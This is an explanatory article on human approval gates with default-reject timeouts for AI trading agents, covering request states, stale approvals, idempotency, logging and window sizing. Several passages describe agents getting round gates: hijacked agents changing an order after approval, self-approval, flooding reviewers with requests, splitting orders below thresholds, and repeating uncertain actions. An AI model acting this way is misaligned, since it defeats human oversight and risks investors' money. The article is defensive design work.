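# Human approval gates with default-reject timeouts in automated trading and other autonomous financial systems

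## What is an approval gate that rejects by default?

An approval gate is a point in software where a proposed action cannot proceed until a person approves it. In finance, the action is usually a payment or an order to buy or sell something. A default-reject timeout is a rule that cancels the request if nobody approves it before a set time.

Suppose an investment account holds 1,000 shares of a company at $50 each. This holding, called the account's position in the stock, is worth $50,000. The account is run by an agent, which here means software, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions such as placing orders. At 10:00 the agent proposes to buy another 2,000 shares. The order's notional value, the total market value of the shares it would buy, is $100,000. Ordinary code checks the order against the account's limits, say $150,000 for one order and $200,000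 for one stock, and the order is within both. The request then joins the approval queue, the list of requests waiting at the gate for a decision. The system notifies the reviewer, the person who approves or rejects the request.

The reviewer has until 10:10 to respond, and those ten minutes are the approval window. She is in a meeting with her phone off. At 10:10 the software cancels the request, the order never reaches the exchange, and the account still holds 1,000 shares. To try again, the agent has to submit a new request at whatever the price is by then.

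### Why silence needs a rule of its own

The reviewer has neither approved nor rejected the order, and the software cannot determine why. She may be asleep or undecided, the notification may have failed, or she may dislike the trade and assume that ignoring it is enough. The software's designer therefore has to choose in advance whether it should keep waiting, send the order anyway or cancel it.

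While a request waits for approval, the reasons for the trade go out of date. A reviewer who approves a purchase the morning after the agent requested it is approving a stale request, one whose price, position or other premises have changed since the agent made it. Long waits are fairly common. Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, describes a personal trading agent that runs on a paper account, which uses real prices but simulated money. For two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve every change that the agent's nightly review proposed to its own trading strategies. The median decision time for the six proposals was 8.8 hours. The fastest decision took 11 minutes, and the slowest, which ran over a weekend, took 80.7 hours. The approval links in AllPath's notifications expire after 24 hours, so the slowest request evidently stayed open after its link expired. A default-reject timeout has to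 close the request itself, not just the link.

Some bank services treat silence as consent, including certain versions of positive pay, which screens cheques for fraud. If an agent's purchases were handled this way, trades would go through unreviewed whenever the reviewer was away. Cancelling unanswered trades prevents bad ones from going through in her absence, though the account may also miss a good one.

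On its face, the default-reject rule guards against an absent reviewer but not an inattentive one. A reviewer who taps "approve" without reading sends the software the same signal as one who spent five minutes on the order, and the timeout never takes effect because someone answered in time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this problem in its scale of agent autonomy, which runs from T0 (the agent cannot act at all) to T4 (it acts with no approval at the time). At T2 a person approves every material action, but an agent earns that rating only if the approval log shows reviewers taking time, sometimes editing proposals and sometimes rejecting them. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, Hsu and colleagues would rate the agent T3, whatever its settings.

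### How the gate differs from other trading controls

Trading firms had several ways to stop bad orders long before language models could place trades. The approval gate works alongside these controls and is easy to confuse with them.

| Control | What sets it off | Who decides | What happens if nobody is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block | An order crosses a limit | Software | The order stops |
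| Soft block | An order crosses a warning level | The trader who entered it | The order waits for that trader |
| Approval gate with default-reject timeout | The agent proposes an action that needs approval | A reviewer | The software cancels the request when the window closes |
| Kill switch | Someone, or an automatic trigger, activates it | Whoever holds the switch | Trading continues unless a trigger fires |
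| Monitoring after the trade | An alert or a scheduled review | Trading or risk staff | The trade stands |

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) distinguishes between hard and soft blocks on trades. A hard block stops a trade that hits a threshold, and the individual trader cannot override it. A soft block is a warning that the trader can override. In the notice, the British bank supervisor fined a Citigroup subsidiary over its trading controls. In May 2022 a trader at the firm meant to enter a basket of shares with a notional value of $58 million, but entered one of $444 billion and overrode the soft blocks. No hard block covered the total notional value of a basket, although the firm's New York desk had one. Sales of $1.4 billion went through on European exchanges before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest.

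With a soft block, the person who may have made a mistake decides whether it is one. An approval gate gives the decision to someone else, and can do so even when the order is nowhere near a limit. The $100,000 order in the example broke no rule, but a threshold cannot determine whether buying the stock was a good idea. In Zhang's deployment, the operator rejected two of the six proposed strategy changes, although both had passed every check in code. Each would have added a purchase near the market price after the stock had risen. The operator believed that semiconductor shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for a fall. Only a person in the loop could have raised this kind of objection. Zhang does not report the account's returns, so readers cannot judge whether the operator was right.

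An approval gate can also handle exceptions to a hard block. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the British version of European rules on algorithmic trading, requires firms to automatically block orders that fall outside set prices, values and volumes. A firm can submit a blocked order only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk management function verifies the order and a designated individual authorises it.

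A kill switch stops all trading across a system and usually cancels open orders. The FCA Handbook requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue they trade on. This does not reverse orders that have already gone through, and a manual switch depends on somebody noticing trouble. If nobody acts, trading continues, whereas a default-reject gate would block the proposed trade. The Handbook also contains one control that resembles the gate. After a set number of repeated executions, a firm's system must disable itself and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

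Monitoring comes later still. The FCA Handbook requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, which is slow relative to the market, though quick for a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, separates approval before an action from review after it. It also describes escalation triggers, which let an agent run freely until it meets a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, and then make it stop and request approval. In the terms used here, triggers are one way to decide which requests go to the gate.

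Reviewing an action afterwards does more or less harm depending on whether the action can be undone. After the first two and a half weeks, Zhang let the agent's nightly strategy changes take effect without approval for five weeks. The agent added 19 trading rules in that time, and the operator later removed 11 of them, at a median lag of eight days. Zhang notes that some removals may have been part of a wider reorganisation, so they do not prove that the rules were bad. The operator can delete a rule in a moment, but the account can only get out of a purchase already made under that rule by selling at the current price.

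### The two older ideas behind the design

The requirement for a second person comes from banking, where it has names such as dual control and maker-checker. The IT Handbook's *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*, a guide for examiners of US banks, describes the routine for payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's transfer system. One employee enters the payment order, and an independent employee at a second terminal checks that it is accurate and properly authorised. The bank should send the order to the Federal Reserve only after that check. Under the NCUA's *Wire Transfer Review Procedures*, examiners of credit unions similarly check for adequate separation between the people who initiate wires, those who approve them and those who reconcile the records.

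In this scheme, the agent is the initiator and the reviewer is the approver. This arrangement is attractive for small operations. The IT Handbook says that a less complex bank may struggle to separate duties completely, and it recommends substitutes such as rotating duties among staff. A single investor with an agent can separate the initiation of a trade from its approval, provided that the agent cannot approve its own requests.

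That condition can fail without anyone intending it. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines how the broker tastytrade connects agents to its customers' accounts. Each order needs a token from a trial run, but the same agent requests the token and uses it within 60 seconds. The check therefore only confirms that the agent's two calls match, even though it looks like a second approval.

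The other idea, that no answer means no, comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One was fail-safe defaults, which means that a user has no access until the system finds a reason to grant it. They credited this principle to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Another was separation of privilege, the rule that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, as in a bank safe-deposit box. The paper's glossary also defines a "prescript", a term close to "approval gate", as a rule that people must follow before access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed.

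*Principles*, a set of university lecture slides (Levchenko, 2017), reprints an argument for fail-safe defaults based on what happens when a designer makes a mistake. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse people who should get in, so they complain and someone fixes it. A faulty mechanism that excludes people tends to let the wrong ones in, and normal use may never reveal the fault. The same reasoning favours cancelling trades by default. If the notification service breaks, a default-reject rule stops the agent's trades, while a default-approve rule lets them continue and everything looks normal.

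This reasoning assumes that people notice refusals quickly, which is less reliable in trading. In Zhang's deployment, all four live strategies once sat in "draft" status for days. The system did not monitor drafts, so their stop-losses (orders to sell if the price falls too far) were never active, yet every page of the interface displayed the strategies as usual. No request had expired, but the case shows that inaction can go unnoticed for days when nobody is waiting for a result.

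Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that denying by default works only if denial leaves the system in a safe state. Denying access to information does, since a user who is refused a file is no worse off than before. Denying control of something already in motion may not, and his examples include pilots who could not override faulty anti-stall software. Cancelling the $100,000 purchase leaves the investment account as it was, but cancelling the sale of a falling stock leaves the account exposed to further losses. A default that suits new purchases may therefore be wrong for a risk-reducing order, meaning one that shrinks an existing exposure.

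### Why agents have made the design current

Both ideas are decades old, but who initiates the transaction has changed. Retail brokers now accept orders from customers' agents, and the software around those agents is very new. Wang and Saxena found 215 public code repositories for agents that trade options (contracts to buy or sell a stock later at a fixed price), and 198 of them dated from 2026. The count overstates serious use, since 129 of them appeared in the two weeks around a single hackathon. Wang and Saxena scored 26 systems in detail, including every broker interface they found and the more popular open-source projects. Seventeen of the 26 can execute orders with no mandatory human step.

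*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes how agents propose actions at machine speed while approvals and audits happen at human speed. Fatmi's system sits between agents and the tools they use, and it permits each action, denies it or defers it to a person. If a policy is missing or a component fails, the action does not go ahead. In a test of 200 timeouts and kill-switch activations, the system denied or deferred every action. On a trading desk, a deferred order, unlike a denied one, stays in a queue and still needs a rule for when the wait ends.

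The speed mismatch also limits where a gate makes sense. US stock markets are open for six and a half hours a day, so an agent that proposed one order a minute would produce 390 requests a day. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need thirteen hours. High-frequency trading, where programs react in microseconds, is too fast for a gate. So is card-fraud screening, which Hsu and colleagues use as their example of T4, because the software approves or declines within milliseconds under rules that people set beforehand. Gates suit decisions that can wait minutes or hours, such as a wire transfer, a new investment or a change of strategy. AllPath is at this slower end, checking its trading rules against live prices every 15 to 60 minutes. Even there, only twelve stock orders went through the approval queue in seven and a half weeks, and the operator approved eleven. Only automated code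 checks applied to the other orders, including the automatic stop-loss sales.

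## How does a request pass through the gate?

The software behind an approval gate stores a record of each request, with the order's details, the request's deadline and its current state, such as "pending" or "expired". Strict rules limit which states can follow each state. This table gives a workable set of rules for a trading gate.

| From | To | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Pending | The order passes every hard limit |
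| Proposed | Rejected | The order breaks a hard limit |
| Pending | Approved | A reviewer approves before the deadline |
| Pending | Rejected | A reviewer says no |
| Pending | Expired | The deadline passes |
| Pending | Superseded | The agent submits a newer version |
| Approved | Executing | A fresh check passes and one program claims the order |
| Approved | Rejected | The fresh check fails |
| Approved | Expired | The order misses its deadline for sending |
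| Executing | Executed | The broker confirms the trade |
| Executing | Failed | The broker refuses the order |

Rejected, expired, superseded, executed and failed are final states, so another attempt needs a new request.

Take the earlier order for 2,000 shares at $50, in an account that already holds 1,000. The agent sets a limit price of $50, so the broker may pay less but not more. At 10:00 the order passes the code checks and joins the queue with a deadline of 10:10. This time the reviewer is at her desk, and she approves the order at 10:07. The software checks it again, claims it and sends it to the broker, which reports the purchase seconds later.

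The software checks each order against the hard limits first, so the reviewer doesn't waste time on orders that break them. For example, an order for 4,000 shares would cost $200,000, which exceeds the account's limit of $150,000 per order. If she approved it before the limits ran, the software would have to either overrule her or treat her approval as permission to break the limit. Zhang's AllPath, the source of several rules in this section, also applies its caps before an order reaches the queue.

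### Why approval leads to a second check

In the simplest design, approval sends the order straight to the broker without checking it again. Suppose that at 10:02, two minutes after the first order of $100,000 was checked, the agent also asks to buy 1,500 shares of the same stock for $75,000. The account already holds $50,000 of the stock, so the first order alone would bring the holding to $150,000 and the second alone would bring it to $125,000. Both orders pass their checks because each total is within the $200,000 limit for one stock. The reviewer approves the smaller order at 10:04 and the larger one at 10:07, when its check is seven minutes old. If both go through, the account holds $225,000 of the stock, which is over the limit.

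Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, calls this a stale approval and gives the example of a team that has spent nine of its ten budget credits. Either of two one-credit transfers would fit the budget, but both together would exceed it. In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Software that checked the budget and then made the transfer separately let through about 80, while software that combined the check and the transfer into one protected step let through exactly 50.

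In Faramesh, Fatmi's system for permitting, denying or deferring an agent's actions, an approval updates the system's state, as a new account balance would. The software then evaluates the action again instead of sending the order directly. Fatmi writes the rule as *d* = Eval(*A*, *P*, *S*), where *A* is the action, *P* the policies, *S* the system's state and *d* the decision. At 10:00 the state contains no approval, so the decision is to defer. At 10:07 it contains the approval and the 1,500 shares bought at 10:04, so the decision is to deny.

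Under this rule, a reviewer's approval cannot override a hard limit, and a limit tightened at 10:05 applies to an order submitted at 10:00. A permit can also carry a validity window. If the window ends before the action runs, the system has to evaluate the action again.

The second check helps only if it covers the right facts. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates this with several sessions of an agent working on one file. The first session read the file and queued a change for approval. A second session then obtained its own approval and changed the file. When the first session's approval came through, the software confirmed the user, the file, the type of operation and the permission, but it didn't compare the file's version, so it overwrote the newer change. For a stock order, the equivalent of the file's version is the account's current holdings, cash,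 open orders and limits, along with the market price.

Rechecking stops bad orders but can waste the reviewer's work, since she may approve an order that no longer fits within the limit. Alternatively, the software can reserve room for the order while she decides. It would count the first order's $100,000 against the stock limit from 10:00 and refuse the 1,500-share order at 10:02. In Peng's tests, transfers waited for approval while others drew on the same budget. Every waiting transfer lost its room in the budget and failed after approval when the software only rechecked, but all of them went through when it used reservations.

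If nobody reviews an order, its reservation ties up $100,000 of the account's allowance for ten minutes, and the software has to release that amount when the request expires. A reservation also doesn't account for price changes, so the order still needs a second check.

### What an approval covers and who can give it

An approval should apply to one exact order. Otherwise an agent, or someone who has hijacked it, could get approval for a harmless trade and then make a different one. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway that stores the agent's request when it first arrives and executes only that stored copy. If the agent comes back after approval with different details, the gateway refuses to execute anything. The model for this is a European payment rule that ties a payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee, so that changing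 either voids the code.

For a stock order, the approved details should include the account, the stock, whether to buy or sell, the quantity and the limit price. Without the limit price, a purchase that a reviewer approved at $50 might go through at $55.

Common agent software often doesn't ensure that the action it runs is the one a person approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks and similar tools, and could test the link between approval and action in eight. In four of those eight, the action could change after a person had approved it. Two of the four, LangGraph and Agno, ran whatever details were in the saved state when the agent resumed.

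Each approval should also work only once, because a reviewer with a slow connection may tap the link twice, or a colleague may open a forwarded notification. Zhang's approval links stop working after their first use, even if the order then fails. The record of that use must be stored outside the agent's saved progress. In five of the frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues audited, resuming from an earlier save ran the approved action a second time.

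Sometimes the agent revises an order while it awaits approval. If the agent reduces the order from 2,000 shares to 500 at 10:05, the gate should mark the original request as superseded and disable its link. Otherwise the reviewer could approve the old version from an earlier notification, or approve both. Her approval also has to include the identifier of the version she read. Without it, if she taps approve just as the order is replaced, she could approve a version she has never seen.

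The gate offers no protection if the agent can approve its own requests. The agent therefore needs credentials that let it submit requests but not approve them. Telling it in the prompt not to approve them is not enough, because the agent may ignore the instruction or an attacker may override it. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the agent receives only a reference number, and the gateway sends the approval page directly to the user's phone. Many frameworks instead run the approval code in the same process as the agent, where a compromised agent could trigger it.

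### When approval and expiry collide

Suppose the reviewer taps "approve" a fraction of a second before 10:10. One part of the software is now handling her approval while another is closing expired requests. If each part reads the request's state first and changes it afterwards, the following can happen:

1. The approval handler reads the state as "pending".
2. The timer also reads "pending", changes the state to "expired" and informs the agent.
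3. The agent submits the same order as a new request.
4. The approval handler, relying on what it read earlier, changes the old request to "approved" and sends the order.
5. The reviewer sees the new request, assumes that her first tap failed and approves again.

The first order is late and the second is a duplicate. In this account the fresh check would catch the duplicate, because 5,000 shares would be worth $250,000. But if each order had been for 500 shares, both would have been within the limits.

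The solution is to combine reading and changing the state in one atomic step, meaning a step that the database completes before anything else can touch the record:

```
Approve:  if state is PENDING and time < deadline
              then state becomes APPROVED

Expire:   if state is PENDING and time >= deadline
              then state becomes EXPIRED

Claim:    if state is APPROVED and time < send-by time
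             and the fresh check passes
              then state becomes EXECUTING
```

Approval and expiry can no longer both succeed, because whichever runs first changes the request's state from "pending". The time has to come from the server's clock, because a phone's clock may be wrong. If the reviewer's tap reaches the server just after 10:10, it is too late, and her screen should show that no order went out.

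The approval step checks the deadline itself because timers can run late. The software company Gloo runs a daily job that rejects requests left pending for more than seven days, so a request can stay open for almost eight. A gate that relied only on such a job would accept approvals that arrived after the deadline but before the job ran.

The claim step prevents a different kind of double order, which could occur when two copies of the order-sending program pick up the same approved request. Only one copy can change the request's state from "approved" to "executing". Fatmi tested a similar rule by sending Faramesh a million copies of one request through 64 parallel workers, and none executed twice. Faramesh identifies copies by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the action's content. But an investor may want to buy 100 shares of the same stock twice. A separate number for each request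 tells the two purchases apart, while the fingerprint still helps to spot repeats.

The send-by time guards against delays after approval. If the reviewer approves at 10:07 but the order-sending program is down until 13:00, the order should not go out three hours late. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that checks for expiry and changed conditions before it claims an action, so an old approval fails that check. At Gloo, some approvals reached the database but not the waiting workflow, which stayed stuck. Gloo now retries the message up to three times. For a trade, retries like this are safe only if the approval has a send-by time.

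### What happens if the software crashes after approval?

If the program crashes before it claims the order, it can restart and try again until the send-by time. If it crashes after the claim, it restarts to find the order marked "executing". The order may never have left, or the broker may have bought the shares and the confirmation was lost. Sending the order again could buy 4,000 shares, and so could marking it as failed, because the agent might then try again. This uncertainty is why *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) treats being eligible to execute, having executed and having an observed outcome as separate conditions.

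In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) keep retries from repeating an action by using an idempotency key, a unique label that the program saves before sending the request and reuses on every retry. A receiving system that supports such keys recognises the label and returns the original result instead of acting again. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the software at different points, no action happened twice as long as the receiving system honoured the key, but duplicates appeared when it did not.

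If a broker does not support these keys, the program should first search the account's orders and trades. If the search does not show what happened, the order should stay in "executing" and a person should investigate. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) applies similar caution to requests for permission. Its client software retries if it could not connect or if the server returned an error, but not if it sent the request and got no response, because the server may already have recorded a decision.

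The agent can also create duplicates by itself. Xu and colleagues ran agents from three model families through 10,152 trials in which the outcome of a high-risk action was uncertain. The agents proposed an equivalent action in 39.8% of the trials. The rate was highest, at 58%, when the action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost.

Single-use approvals do not prevent a request from being carried out twice, because the repeated request gets a new approval. Xu and colleagues attach the permission to the user's original decision, so an equivalent request leads back to the existing record. A trading gate can apply the same idea by refusing any matching order while the first order's outcome is unknown.

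### What should the agent learn when a request expires?

When a request expires, the gate should report that nobody answered and no order was sent, and state whether and when the agent may ask again. It should not report a rejection, because that would imply that a person considered the trade and decided against it. It should not return a general error either, because many agents would treat that as a reason to retry immediately.

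Clear refusals seem to help agents recover. When Xu and colleagues gave agents structured reasons for a refusal, the share of tasks they completed safely rose from 9% to 37%, and to 55% when the agents also used the reason to make a new plan. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, recommends that refusals use fixed codes that software can read. If an agent is refused for sending too many requests, the specification also recommends stating how long to wait. If no wait time is given, the agent should wait longer after each attempt.

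A limit on resubmissions is still necessary, because an agent that can ask indefinitely may eventually get a careless approval. Suppose a reviewer has a 5% chance of approving a bad order without noticing the problem. If the agent submits the order 20 times and each review is independent, the chance that at least one submission is approved is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

None of the seven frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues could test limited the number of approval requests. In five of them, an agent could raise 20 requests in a single turn. The researchers' own gateway merges identical retries and allows one pending request per session and three per user. It also limits each session to six calls a minute and locks out the requester after three denials. Flooding the reviewer with requests still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. The reviewer was simulated, so these figures do not measure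 how often a real person would give in.

A lockout triggered by a reviewer's denials won't activate while she is away, because unanswered requests expire without her denying them. A default-reject gate therefore needs a separate limit for expired requests. It could allow one resubmission, with an updated price and reason, and then accept no more until the reviewer returns to the queue.

The limit should cover similar orders as well as identical ones. Otherwise the agent could change 2,000 shares to 1,999 and start again, or divide the purchase into pieces too small to need approval. Counting requests by stock and direction addresses changes in the number of shares. To address split purchases, Kodathala and colleagues' gateway adds up a user's recent actions and, by default, requires a new approval when they exceed five actions or $200 within ten minutes.

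### When several people must approve

Large payments often need more than one approver. Suppose a company requires two of its three treasury staff to approve a transfer within an hour. The request stays pending after the first approval. If no second approval arrives in time, the request expires and the first approval lapses. Both people must approve the same amount and payee, so any change to the transfer cancels the approvals already given.

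The software also has to check that each approval comes from a different person. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, returns an error if the same user approves twice. Adding an approval and checking the total should be one atomic step, because otherwise the software might lose an approval or start the payment twice when two people approve at the same moment. The company also has to decide whether a single rejection ends the request. Ending it is safer for an outgoing payment, though it lets any approver block the transfer.

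Similar rules apply in digital-asset custody, where a service safeguards the keys that control cryptocurrency. Ripple's *Configurable Approval Timeouts* describes groups of approvers, each with its own time limit of between 5 minutes and 24 hours. The groups approve transactions and can also approve changes to users, policies, saved addresses and the credentials that software uses to connect. These changes need protection because someone who could add a user or rewrite a policy without approval might then be able to make a transfer without anyone's consent.

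### What the log must record

A useful log lets someone reconstruct each decision later, including what the software and the reviewer knew at the time. For the 2,000-share order, it might look like this:

| Time | New state | Who or what acted | Details to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Proposed | Agent | Full order, stated reason, agent version |
| 10:00:01 | Pending | Software | Limits applied, holdings and price used, deadline |
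| 10:07:12 | Approved | Reviewer | Her verified identity, the version she saw |
| 10:07:13 | Executing | Software | Result of the second check, idempotency key |
| 10:07:15 | Executed | Broker | Order number, shares bought, price, time of trade |

Expired requests need their own log entries. The sample log in Cloudflare's guide accepts only "approved" and "rejected", and the guide's timeout code writes nothing to that log, so a developer who copied it would have no record there of requests that nobody answered. Gloo logs each expired request with its age and names the system as the decision-maker. A firm can then count how often its reviewers were absent, which it could not do if expired requests looked like human rejections.

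The reviewer's identity should come from her login. In Cloudflare's sample, the approve button sends the name "admin". That is fine for a demonstration, but in a real log it would not show who approved the payment.

Each decision record in Fatmi's Faramesh system holds a sequence number, the time, the decision, the version of the policy in force, and hashes of the action and the system's state. If the firm has kept the underlying data, it can run old requests through a new policy and see which decisions would change, without placing any orders. The log covers only decisions, so a trading firm also needs the broker's records to know whether an approved order was filled and at what price.

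Each of Fatmi's records also includes a hash of the one before it, so anyone who later alters or deletes an entry breaks the chain. Kodathala and colleagues add a digital signature from the reviewer's phone, which an outsider can check without trusting the firm's database. They found no such signed record in the ten frameworks they audited. A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, so the program that writes the log needs as much protection from the agent as the gate does.

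## How long should a request stay open?

The ten-minute window in the running example is arbitrary. With a shorter window, more good trades expire before anyone sees them, and the reviewer may rush. With a longer one, she answers more requests, but some of the orders she approves will be based on an old price. A sensible length depends on how fast the price moves, how soon she usually answers and how many requests she has to read.

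### How far the price moves while a request waits

Investors measure how much a stock's price moves by its volatility, the standard deviation of its returns over a year. If the returns in different periods are independent, their variances add up. The variance then grows in proportion to time, and the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. For a wait of *t* minutes:

σ(*t*) = annual volatility × √(*t* / 98,280)

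The 98,280 is the number of trading minutes in a year, from 252 days of 390 minutes each. A wait four times as long only doubles the typical move. For a stock with 30% annual volatility, the formula gives these figures:

| Time since the request | One standard deviation | On a $100,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.21% | $214 |
| 10 minutes | 0.30% | $303 |
| 30 minutes | 0.52% | $524 |
| 1 hour | 0.74% | $741 |
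| 4 hours | 1.48% | $1,483 |
| 1 trading day | 1.89% | $1,890 |

If returns follow a normal distribution, the price moves further than this, up or down, about one time in three. The average move is close to zero, since a stock that returns 8% a year gains only about $5 an hour on $100,000. Delay therefore makes the purchase price less certain but raises it very little on average. The agent may also miss a short-lived opportunity it had spotted.

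The same formula can convert a tolerable price move into a time limit. An investor who accepts a typical move of 0.5% can leave a request open for about 27 minutes on this stock, but only about 7 minutes on one with 60% volatility.

These figures assume that prices move at an even pace while the market is open and not at all overnight. But US stocks tend to move more near the open and the close, and they often open at a different price from the previous day's close. *A novel scaling approach for unbiased adjustment of risk estimators* (2023) describes the square-root rule as a good approximation when returns are independent and normally distributed, but notes that financial data often violate both conditions. The rule also requires returns to have a constant variance, according to *On time scaling of semivariance in a jump-diffusion process* (2013). An earnings announcement breaks that condition,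 because the price may jump 5% in a minute.

*Hedging* (2011) cites simulations in which the rule overestimated long-run volatility when researchers scaled up from an unusually volatile day. Scaling down from an annual average causes the opposite error, so on a turbulent day the table understates how far the price may move in the next ten minutes.

### How quickly reviewers answer

In the simplest model of response times, the reviewer is equally likely to answer an open request in any given minute, however long it has waited. Her response times then follow an exponential distribution. If her median is 10 minutes, the share of requests she answers within *t* minutes is 1 − 2^(−*t*/10). She answers 29% within 5 minutes, 50% within 10, 88% within 30 and 98% within an hour.

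Under this model, half of all requests expire with a ten-minute window, but most of those would be answered within half an hour. The longer window adds price risk only to orders approved after the first ten minutes, because an order approved after four minutes is four minutes old under either window.

The exponential model fails when the reviewer is asleep or away, as data on email replies show. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) studied about two million Yahoo Mail users. The median reply took 47 minutes, but the mean was 1,157 minutes, or more than 19 hours. An exponential distribution with the same median would have a mean of 68 minutes, and almost no reply would take longer than a day, but nearly a tenth of the actual replies did. Replies were slower to messages that arrived at night or on weekends. An urgent alert should get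 a faster answer than an ordinary email, but these figures leave out messages that never got a reply.

Researchers disagree about what causes the very long gaps. *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* attributes them to priorities, since people who do important tasks first may leave others for a very long time. In *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009) found that daily and weekly cycles, along with bursts of activity, could explain the gaps between the emails a person sends. They tested 394 university accounts and could reject their own model for only one, compared with 344 for a rival model. In *Understanding the Heavy Tailed Dynamics in Human Behavior*, Ross (2015) used social media data and found that cycles and bursts explained only part of the pattern. Either cause could make a trading request expire,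 because a reviewer won't answer at 3 a.m. and, while at work, may leave an order that looks unimportant until last.

Absences also reduce the benefit of a longer window. Suppose the reviewer is away for the day when 20% of requests arrive, and answers the others in a median time of 10 minutes. A 30-minute window gives her time to answer 70% of all requests, and a one-hour window raises this only to 79%. Once a request has gone unanswered for 30 minutes, there is a two-in-three chance that she is away. The problem is worse for cryptocurrency, which trades around the clock, because a person who works 40 hours a week is on duty only 24% of the time.

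More approvers can help if the gate doesn't need all of them to respond. Ripple recommends requiring a majority of a group rather than every member, because some may be unavailable. If each of three people has an 88% chance of answering within half an hour, all three will do so 68% of the time, but at least two will do so 96% of the time. This assumes that their absences are unrelated, which is unlikely if they work in the same office and go home at about the same time.

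A firm can measure response times from its own log, but counting only answered requests makes reviewers look faster than they are. If the true median is 10 minutes and the window is also 10 minutes, the answered requests will have a median of about 4 minutes, because the slower half of requests expire unanswered. The firm should include expired requests as "longer than 10 minutes" when it calculates the median.

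It should also repeat the measurement, since response times change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, possibly because of a backlog.

### When requests arrive faster than people can read them

The calculations so far treat each request separately, but a reviewer can read only one at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that people took a median of 38.6 seconds to read a full log of an agent's actions. At that rate, one person can review at most 93 requests an hour. If the agent submits 120 an hour, then once the queue has filled up, the timer will reject about 27 an hour, more than a fifth of the total, before anyone reads them.

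Even 93 is optimistic. It allows no breaks, and a few long reviews would pull the average time above the median.

A longer window doesn't solve a steady overload. Suppose the reviewer takes the oldest request first. With a ten-minute window, requests start to expire after about 35 minutes, and from then on every request she reads is almost ten minutes old. With a one-hour window, they start to expire after about three and a half hours. After that, the requests she reads are almost an hour old, and 27 an hour still expire. If she takes the newest first, the requests she reads are fresher, but the same number expire.

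The firm needs either a second reviewer or fewer requests. It can reduce requests by exempting small trades. An example policy in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires a person's approval only for orders above $20,000.

A longer window does help with a burst. Suppose an agent submits 40 orders when the market opens and nothing else for the rest of the hour. With a ten-minute window, the reviewer has time for 15 of them and the other 25 expire, even though 40 an hour is less than half her capacity. She could finish all 40 in about 27 minutes, so a half-hour window would be enough.

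### Limiting the price as well as the time

A timer is only a rough measure of staleness, because the stock may barely move in an hour or may jump a minute after the request. The order's $50 limit applies to the price itself, so if the stock has risen to $50.20, the purchase has to wait until the price falls to $50 or below.

With a limit order, the purchase may not happen. In a disclosure attached to Praissman's *How to Connect Claude AI and ChatGPT to Your IBKR Account* (2026), the broker Interactive Brokers warns that orders generally guarantee a fill or a price, but not both. If the limit is the original price, there is about a 50% chance that the stock will be above the limit when she approves. Under the same assumptions as the table, raising the limit to $50.25 reduces that chance to about 5% after ten minutes and 25% after an hour, but the account may pay up to $500 more for its 2,000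 shares.

An unfilled limit order can also remain open at the broker after its approval window closes. If a reviewer approves a buy order at 10:07 while the price is above the limit, the order could still fill at 15:30. The gate should therefore send the broker a cancellation time with the order.

A limit on a purchase doesn't protect against a fall in price. If bad news sends the stock to $45, the order fills immediately, even though the agent's reason for buying may no longer hold. A price band voids the request if the price moves too far in either direction. For the $50 stock, a 1% band would run from $49.50 to $50.50.

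The designer has to decide when to check the band. For this stock, a single check at approval, an hour after the request, would void about 18% of requests. Checking throughout the hour and voiding at the first crossing would void about 35%, because the price often leaves the band and returns. Continuous checking also catches a stock that jumped on news and fell back, which may deserve another review. Ordinary movement would take the price outside the band within ten minutes for only about one request in 500, so a crossing that early probably has another cause.

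A band works only with current prices. If the price feed freezes at $50, the software will detect no movement however far the stock falls. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* includes a maximum age for market data, along with conditions such as volatility, trading halts and the spread between buying and selling prices. The reviewer can judge price moves within the band if the screen shows them to her. Zhang's approval cards display the price when the rule fired, the live price and the difference between them.

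Requests still need to expire when the price hasn't moved, because the account may need its cash for something else or the company may be about to report its results. Requests left open indefinitely also increase the risk of unauthorised approvals if someone takes over an approver's account, according to *When do payment approval requests expire?*, a help page from the business banking service Meow.

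### Tying expiry to market hours

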